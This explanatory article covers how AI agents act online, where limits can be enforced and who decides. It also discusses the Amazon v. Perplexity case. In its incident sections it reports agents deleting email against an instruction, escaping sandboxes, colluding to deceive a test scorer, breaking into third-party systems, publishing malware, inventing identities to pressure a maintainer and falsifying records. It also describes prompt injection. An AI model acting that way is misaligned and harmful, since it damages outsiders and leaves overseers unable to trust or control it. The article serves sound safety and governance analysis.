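# Controlling AI agents: what they may do online and who decides

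## What an AI agent does online and where limits can be placed

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers with text and leaves the reader to decide what to do with it, an agent can log in to an account, fill in a form, change a file or send a message. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes what happened and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents pose different risks from ordinary text-producing models because they take actions in pursuit of goals.

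The model in an AI agent takes in text and produces text, and it cannot reach a mailbox or a bank on its own. Ordinary software called the harness passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. Tools are the functions and services that the harness offers the model, such as a mailbox search or a command to send a message. To use a tool on someone's account, the harness also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system.

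The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the agent and controls its harness, credentials and network access. The operator may be the developer, another company, or the user running a program on a laptop. A third party is anyone affected by the agent who neither runs it nor gave it its task.

### One request, from the instruction to the mail service

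Suppose a user tells an agent to sort a Gmail inbox and suggest what to delete, but delete nothing until the user agrees. The user is the principal, the company that sells the agent as an online service is the operator, and everyone who has written to the user is a third party.

The harness first combines the user's request with the operator's standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes all of it to the model. Both the user and the operator can already set limits at this stage. The user can decline to connect the mailbox, and the operator can leave the delete tool off the list so that the model has no way to request a deletion.

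Next the model reads the messages and picks an action. It may decline to delete anything, or stop and ask, and developers train models to do both. But both responses depend on the user's condition still being in the text that the model receives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same task in *Lost in Context Compaction*, prompted by a real inbox deletion in February 2026. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can run, tools to list, read and delete mail, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions. When the conversation grew too long, the harness replaced it with a summary, as harnesses commonly do, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletion. The agent then deleted mail in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the user's condition. With the condition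 restated straight after the summary, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. These rates come from one model and one way of summarising, so they don't indicate how often a current product fails, but they show that a limit stated only in the conversation can be lost even though nobody revoked it.

The inbox creates a second problem, because strangers can write to it. Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. The company trains its models to recognise such text and monitors for attacks, but says that even together these defences don't guarantee protection.

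To delete a message, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and the message. The mailbox doesn't change until the harness carries out that request. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' requests, places its check here because the tool call is "the point at which text becomes action". In that design, a separate gateway returns a verdict before the harness acts. A harness can also pause and show the user an approval request, which requires them to allow or refuse the proposed action. Anthropic lets users of its apps choose whether to always allow each action, require approval for it or block it.

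The harness often relies on a label to determine which calls to pause for approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex always asks before a call to a connected tool that carries a "destructive" label. The tool's supplier provides the label. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, call such labels hints and warn that a supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

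To carry out the call, the harness presents its credential. Google divides access to Gmail into named permissions, or scopes, which the user confirms when connecting an app. One scope covers only reading, and another covers only sending. An agent that reads and files messages needs gmail.modify, which also covers composing and sending. So a user who only wants messages filed also gives the agent the power to email anyone. Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Google advises app makers to follow the first half of that rule, limiting access to what the task needs, by choosing the narrowest scope they can. But an operator can choose only from the scopes Google offers.

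The credential also leaves out most of what the user asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as email.send does not encode the task, the recipient or any limit on content. In an example from Zhou and Zhang's *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the operator's policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that holds only a general permission to send mail. If the agent now writes to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the message. The policy and the mail service both worked correctly, but the credential did not carry the restriction from one to the other. Theft makes this worse, because *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes today's agent credentials as broadly scoped secrets that software can export, and anyone who holds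 a copy can use it.

The request now has to cross a network. An operator can run the agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, systems and networks it can reach. The settings in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* let an operator cut off the internet altogether, permit only listed domains, or permit only the types of web request that normally fetch information without changing it. These settings are too coarse for the inbox. A list that includes Gmail allows the agent to delete messages as well as search them, while a fetch-only rule stops it from deleting messages but also from filing them. The operator must also know where each connection starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes tools that connect from the operator's own environment from remote tools that connect from OpenAI's service. In its Chrome browser, Google keeps one list of sites whose content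 the agent may read and another of sites where it may also act. An employer's firewall, or a company that filters traffic for many websites, could also refuse the request.

The mail service is the last place where a limit can be set. According to Google's *Resolve errors*, Gmail rejects a request if the token has expired or lacks the right scope, if the administrators of the user's domain have disabled the app, or if the account has exceeded its usage or sending limits. None of these checks covers whether the user agreed to the deletion, and Gmail could hardly check that, since that sentence never left the operator's system.

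### What an agent can do and what it may do

What an agent can do depends on its tools, its credentials and the networks it can reach. Authorization is what someone entitled to decide has allowed it to do. A deletion can therefore pass every technical check even though the user forbade it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the list of available tools, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it may invoke.

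An agent can build up permissions well beyond what any person meant to grant, and this gap tends to widen as operators connect more services. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that once an agent has authenticated to a server under the Model Context Protocol, it can use every tool on that server, with no separate check for each. Delegation, the passing of limited authority from a principal to an agent or from one agent to another, can have the same effect even when each agent stays within its limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes one purchase, and the agent hands the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Each buys one, so the user gets two.

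Information can guide an agent without giving it any new permission. If the user has allowed a message to Alice, the agent can get her address from a trusted address book. But a document in the inbox that asks the agent to copy in Bob does not give it permission to do so, however relevant the document looks. A person would usually see the difference at once, but a model receives both the address and the request as text. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

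They also argue that whether a tool such as mailbox search is harmless or dangerous depends on what else the agent can use in the same session. They worry about the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An inbox agent with gmail.modify gets all three from a single credential, because the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send email.

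### Reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting

"Access to email" covers actions with very different consequences. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) arranges a personal agent's permissions in a tree that separates reading the inbox, drafting a reply, sending mail, making a payment and deleting files. Gmail's scopes divide permissions differently.

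| Action | Permission it needs | Can the user undo it? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | gmail.readonly | Nothing in the mailbox changes, but information can leak | The sender, if the contents travel further |
| Draft a reply | gmail.compose, which also allows sending | Yes | Nobody, until someone sends it |
| File a message or move it to the trash | gmail.modify, which also allows sending | Yes, while the message is in the trash | Usually nobody |
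| Send a message | gmail.send | No | The recipient |
| Delete a message permanently | Full mailbox access | No | Usually nobody |
| Buy something through a link in a message | A payment credential, separate from Gmail | Only if the seller or the bank agrees | The seller and the bank |

Reversibility matters because it determines how much harm a mistake does. If the agent moves a wanted message to the trash, the user loses a minute. Google's *Method* reference for programmers states that permanent deletion "cannot be undone" and recommends the trash instead. Withdrawing the agent's credential afterwards blocks future requests, but Zhou and Zhang point out that it neither cancels a request already submitted nor recalls information that someone has already received. Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether an action took place. Google warns that a success code from Gmail does not prove that the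 service sent the message, and an agent that tries again to be safe may send it twice.

The effect on outsiders raises a different issue: consent. A user can accept the risk of losing old newsletters, but it is much less clear that they can accept, on a friend's behalf, the risk that the agent forwards the friend's medical news to the wrong person. The friend didn't choose the agent, sees no approval requests and can't change its settings.

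Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's business customers and other programmers who build on its models. About 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications, and all the calls came from one company's traffic. Nearly half were for software engineering, so the figures could be quite different for agents that handle email.

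### Rules, deciders and enforcement

Arguments about controlling agents often mix up three questions: which actions an agent may take, who decides that, and what enforces the decision. The rule "No deletion without the user's agreement" answers only the first. The user might set that rule, the operator might set it for all its customers, or a legislature might require it of every operator. Whoever sets it, the rule could be enforced by a sentence in the agent's instructions, an approval request in the harness, or a credential that does not permit deletion, and these differ greatly in strength. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the users had made a clear decision, but the enforcement failed.

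Keeping the questions apart also shows that some disagreements are smaller than they look. Someone can believe that users should choose the limits and that only the operator's software can make them stick. A government could write a rule and leave websites to enforce it. There are six main views on where control should lie:

- Users should decide what their agents may do, since the agents act on their behalf and with their accounts.
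- Websites should decide whether agents may enter and what they may do there, since the systems belong to them.
- Operators should build limits into the harness, credentials and sandbox, so that an agent's conduct does not depend on the model following instructions.
- Agents should carry identification that others can verify, and websites and the bodies that run shared internet infrastructure should strengthen their defences against harmful automated activity.
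- Governments should set binding limits, since private parties may lack the incentive or the power to protect everyone whom agents affect.
- Developers and operators should not deploy some agents at all, because no available limit makes their risks acceptable.

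## What happened when agents went beyond their limits

A control incident occurs when an agent breaches its operator's limits by taking significant actions it was not instructed to take. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, an agent deleted one user's email, and agents in a series of security tests reached the systems of people who had nothing to do with the tests.

Attacks that people direct an agent to carry out are a separate problem, though their victims may suffer just as much. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped an espionage campaign that ran largely through Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. In the test cases below, by contrast, someone had told the agent to attack a practice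 target, but nobody had told it to attack the outsiders it reached.

### Summer Yue's inbox

An agent's deletion of emails in February prompted the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut the program down.

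Yue was both the user and the operator, and the limit she set existed only as a sentence in the conversation. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the conversation to make room, and she believes her instruction was lost at that point. Wang and colleagues later produced the same failure with a different model, which makes her explanation plausible. It may be incomplete, though, because Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files, and she said she might have missed one.

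It isn't certain how much mail she lost. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete them. Both accounts seem to be based on Yue's own posts.

Afterwards the agent apologised and told her that it had saved the approval rule to its memory and that "It won't happen again." This is little reassurance, because a saved rule is still only text that the model may lose or fail to follow.

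Yue noticed the problem as it happened and told the public. People who are less interested in AI safety, or more embarrassed, may well lose mail the same way without any database recording it.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. It relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the public internet.

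The agents got out on July 8. Over the following days they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them as a starting point. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 to store material, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and had never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

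The most detailed account of why they did it is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

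Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though neither OpenAI nor the makers of ExploitGym had intended that. Within hours, the agents on the message board had worked out how to produce a valid flag without doing the exercise. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag this way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat.

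This corrects a July report in Fortune (2026), which described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The investigators' findings are compatible with that, but they rule out an innocent misunderstanding, because agents joined the attack despite recognising in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Some also researched how to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

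Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On July 19 an alert about different activity inside OpenAI's own systems led to an investigation. By July 20 OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its role public on July 21, eight days after the intrusion ended.

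It could have found out much earlier. OpenAI lists a series of warnings:

- On May 26 an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call responders advised that the test could continue.
- On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before agents reached the internet again.

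Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

The May events deserve more attention than they have had, because those agents weren't doing security exercises. One had to complete a spreadsheet during a training run, but the spreadsheet relied on linked files that the agent couldn't open. It tried to break through an internal system to get them, and failed. Another needed a protein database and searched Hugging Face for it using someone else's login token. So the objection that the agents broke into systems because OpenAI had told them to fits the July events much better than the May ones.

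The independent investigation also had limits. It mainly covered July 7 to 13, so it did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR says no redaction was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

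### Four break-ins from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, had identified three break-ins by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on July 27. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

In these tests, which resembled OpenAI's, Claude had to find a flag hidden in a fictional company's network. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

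Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used that company's credentials to get into a database. Early on, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the internet it was using was fake.

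An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The search missed a fourth case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic found this only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, and found nothing else as severe. It published the fourth case and the results of the wider search in September.

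When Anthropic published its July account, it had made contact with two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had not looked for these intrusions, quite possibly nobody would ever have connected them with an AI agent.

It's harder to say which limit the agents crossed, because the instructions never said which systems were in scope. "You have no internet access" describes a situation but doesn't forbid anything. The agents lacked authorization from the owners of the systems they entered, and no one at Anthropic or Irregular could have given them that. In July, Anthropic relied on the ambiguity in the instructions when it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

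By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributes the behaviour to two faults: the models' reasoning favoured conclusions that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. Its evidence comes largely from restarting the models partway through the original transcripts with details changed. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, may have been luck, because the model continued in most reruns.

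Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The same caution applies to the Hugging Face investigation, since its account of the agents' motives relies heavily on their messages and written reasoning.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in the same month. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a security challenge in a simulated network, and the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

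In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the worst sequence, between July 25 and 28, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people for them or their AI coding tools to run. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

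AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran. The institute published its account on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

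As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, these agents used legitimate internet access for something AISI hadn't anticipated, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. But the runs weren't independent trials. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind. That one unusual run could explain much of the difference between models.

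Agents faced blocked tasks in all three organisations' tests. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible exercises, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, and a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doubts that better-designed tests would be enough to stop agents going out of scope, because in some runs the agent did so even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

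| Case | What the agent was asked to do | Limit it crossed | Outsiders affected | Who noticed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, February | Suggest what to delete | Wait for approval | None known | Yue, as it happened | She posted about it herself |
| Hugging Face, July | Break into practice software | Stay offline and apart from other agents | Hugging Face, an Organization 1 user, a Modal customer | Hugging Face | OpenAI's role: 8 days after the intrusion ended |
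| Anthropic's tests, from January | Find a flag in a fictional network | No authorization from the systems' owners | Several companies, including a security firm | Anthropic, by searching old records | About three months for the earliest of the first three cases, about eight for the fourth |
| AISI's tests, July | Solve a challenge in a simulated network | Stay within the scope of the test | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | A maintainer refused the code; AISI's monitoring raised the alarm | 7 days after the alert |

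### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 1 run in 12. These rates measure different things, so neither is a general probability that an agent will go beyond its limits. AISI gave every agent an open connection and a hard problem, and counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a much larger and more varied set of tests.

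Opportunity matters just as much in the Hugging Face case. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but more than half of the 1,200 that took part on the message board. Nobody knows how many of the remaining agents would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

There is no comparable count for ordinary use. The public knows about Yue's inbox because she posted about it, and about the test cases because a few organisations searched their records and published what they found. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and reported no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Few other organisations have published even that much, and Anthropic's experience shows that a first search can miss something serious. If a company hasn't searched its records, the lack of reported incidents is not evidence that its agents stayed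 within their limits.

Both developers argue that their commercial products would have fared better. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic tested its safeguards against the transcripts of its three main incidents and found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. The safeguard that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. The companies ran these tests themselves, on incidents they already knew about. The results give some reason to expect fewer such break-ins from products than from tests with the filters off. They are much weaker evidence about failures like Yue's, where the agent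 used access that its user had given it and no one was attacking anything.

Another difference from ordinary use makes the tests worse for outsiders. Someone who buys an agent has at least chosen to use it, and a website can publish terms for automated visitors. Hugging Face, the open-source maintainer and the companies that Claude broke into had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They didn't know one was under way, and they could stop it only with their own defences.

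Much of this evidence still comes from the organisations whose agents caused the trouble. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to employees, who may share confidential information with it. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but the two had not agreed what the review would cover when AISI published its report.

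## The case for letting users decide

People already do most things online through software that acts for them. A browser fetches pages, a password manager fills in login forms, and a mail program hides junk. Supporters of user control regard an AI agent as another such program. They think that if a customer may search a shop, compare prices and place an order by hand, the customer may also have an agent do the same with the same account. Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in agent, argued before a US appeals court in April 2026 that its agent acts no differently on Amazon from a person using an ordinary browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

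The argument is appealing partly because it requires few concessions. The agent gets no account of its own and no powers that its user lacks. The shop has already agreed to deal with this customer, and it still sets the prices and gets paid.

Letting users decide also appeals to people who distrust websites' motives. Amazon sells advertising on its shopping pages, and agents don't look at advertisements. It also has its own shopping assistant. According to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that US customers who shop through that assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't, though this may only be because keener shoppers use it. If Amazon decides which agents may enter its store, it also decides how much competition its assistant faces. Perplexity and Meta, which makes a rival assistant called Muse,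 want people to shop through their assistants instead, so they too have a commercial interest in what they say about users' rights.

### The economic argument for a right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes this view precise by defining a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The user can revoke this authority. The agent acts as the user's representative, not as a new customer, and can't do anything the user couldn't. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it doesn't entitle anyone to the website's data, a special programming interface or a transferable account.

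Zhang and Xu treat this as a problem of property rights. A contract can't foresee everything, so whoever can decide what it leaves open has more power in later bargaining. A website that can block agents at will has that power. An agent company has to spend money adapting its product to a particular site, and users spend time setting up instructions and learning to check the results. Much of that effort is worth little anywhere else, so once they have made it, the site can demand a larger share of the gains by threatening to block the agent. Economists call this hold-up, and people who expect it invest less.

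Zhang and Xu's model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. As an invented example, suppose that shopping by agent on one site would be worth $90 million to the users, the agent company and the site combined. If the site has a veto, nobody gains anything unless all three agree, and each gets $30 million. If users instead have a protected right to bring their agents, and they and the agent company could make $60 million without any help from the site, the users and the agent company get $40 million each and the site gets $10 million.

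Suppose the agent company first has to spend $35 million on development. Facing a veto, it would lose $5 million, so it wouldn't build the product, even though the product would have been worth $55 million more than it cost. With the right in place, the company would make $5 million and go ahead.

Zhang and Xu don't conclude that users should have the last word, though. An agent company bears only part of the cost when its agent behaves badly. The site, its other customers and people whose data the agent handles bear the rest, so the company has too little reason to spend on safety. The arrangement Zhang and Xu prefer is "certified delegation", in which a site may not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets a verifiable standard. The conditions include:

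- The user has explicitly authorized the agent and can revoke that authorization.
- The agent stays within the task and the user's own privileges.
- It obeys limits on how fast it sends requests and collects no more data than it needs.
- It leaves records that others can audit, so that someone can hold it to account.

The site may still block an agent that does not meet these conditions. An agent that defeats a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or overrides access controls gets no protection.

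This argument is theoretical. Zhang and Xu chose the values in their simulations, and they caution that the results don't estimate what would happen in any particular dispute. Somebody also has to write the standard and certify the agents, so part of the decision passes from the website to a certifier rather than to the user. In their model, platform control can be the better option where other people's privacy matters most. The argument is strongest for services like shopping, where an account mostly holds the customer's own information.

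### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. In a cease-and-desist letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) says that Perplexity had earlier used agents in Amazon accounts that it managed, and had agreed to stop until the two companies settled on terms. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string (text that a browser sends to identify itself) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

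According to PPC Land's account of Amazon's complaint, Amazon then put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. These are Amazon's allegations, but even Zhang and Xu's proposal wouldn't protect the conduct they describe.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder that had disguised its agent as a human customer (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Perplexity replied that users' credentials stayed on their own devices and that Amazon mostly wanted to show people advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025).

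On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Mondaq reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Under that ruling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and an outsider that continues after a cease-and-desist letter violates the CFAA. Amazon had sent such a letter, so the precedent seemed nearly conclusive.

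Two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). On August 4, a three-judge panel overturned it. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether an agent may enter a website on a user's behalf, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

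### Why the court held that the user "accessed" Amazon

The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, because the CFAA punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorization. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy quotes the panel's answer at length in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The panel read "whoever" as a person or an organisation, which excludes Comet's assistant because it is "a tool, not a person". It concluded that the user accesses Amazon, from the user's own computer and with the assistant's help. It distinguished *Power Ventures* on the same basis, since it saw the company in that case as the one entering Facebook's systems.

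The panel supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent. They applied the same reasoning to the California law. They also wrote that an injunction would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

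The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief for Perplexity, called the result right both legally and technically. But the reasoning is open to challenge because Perplexity's own servers help steer the assistant. According to the opinion, as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon. The user chooses the task, and Perplexity's system works out the clicks. The panel acknowledged that the assistant relies on both, but still treated the user as the one who acts. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, expects later courts to look harder at what agent companies do for their users. He thinks a company that does enough will become the legally relevant actor, though nobody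 yet knows how much is enough.

### What the court left undecided, and what happened next

The panel stressed that its ruling was narrow. It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on access under the CFAA and the California law, based on the evidence so far. It said it was not creating a general legal regime for agents, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs). In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service with its own customers.

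That footnote could matter more to users than the rest of the opinion. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms by using an agent. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users, under the CFAA or on other theories. Perplexity's best defence in court therefore moves some legal risk onto the users whose freedom the company says it is defending.

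On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On the evening of September 20, Amazon started blocking Muse from its store, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court.

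The August decision protected users from one reading of a hacking law but did not give them a right to bring an agent. As the Muse episode shows, Amazon could still block the agent by technical means and cite the customer's contract as the reason.

The lawsuit continues. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By December 1 the judge had narrowed the amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If Amazon can show that Perplexity's own staff or machines connected to its store, the reasoning that protected Perplexity in August may not help it.

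### How a website could check a user's permission

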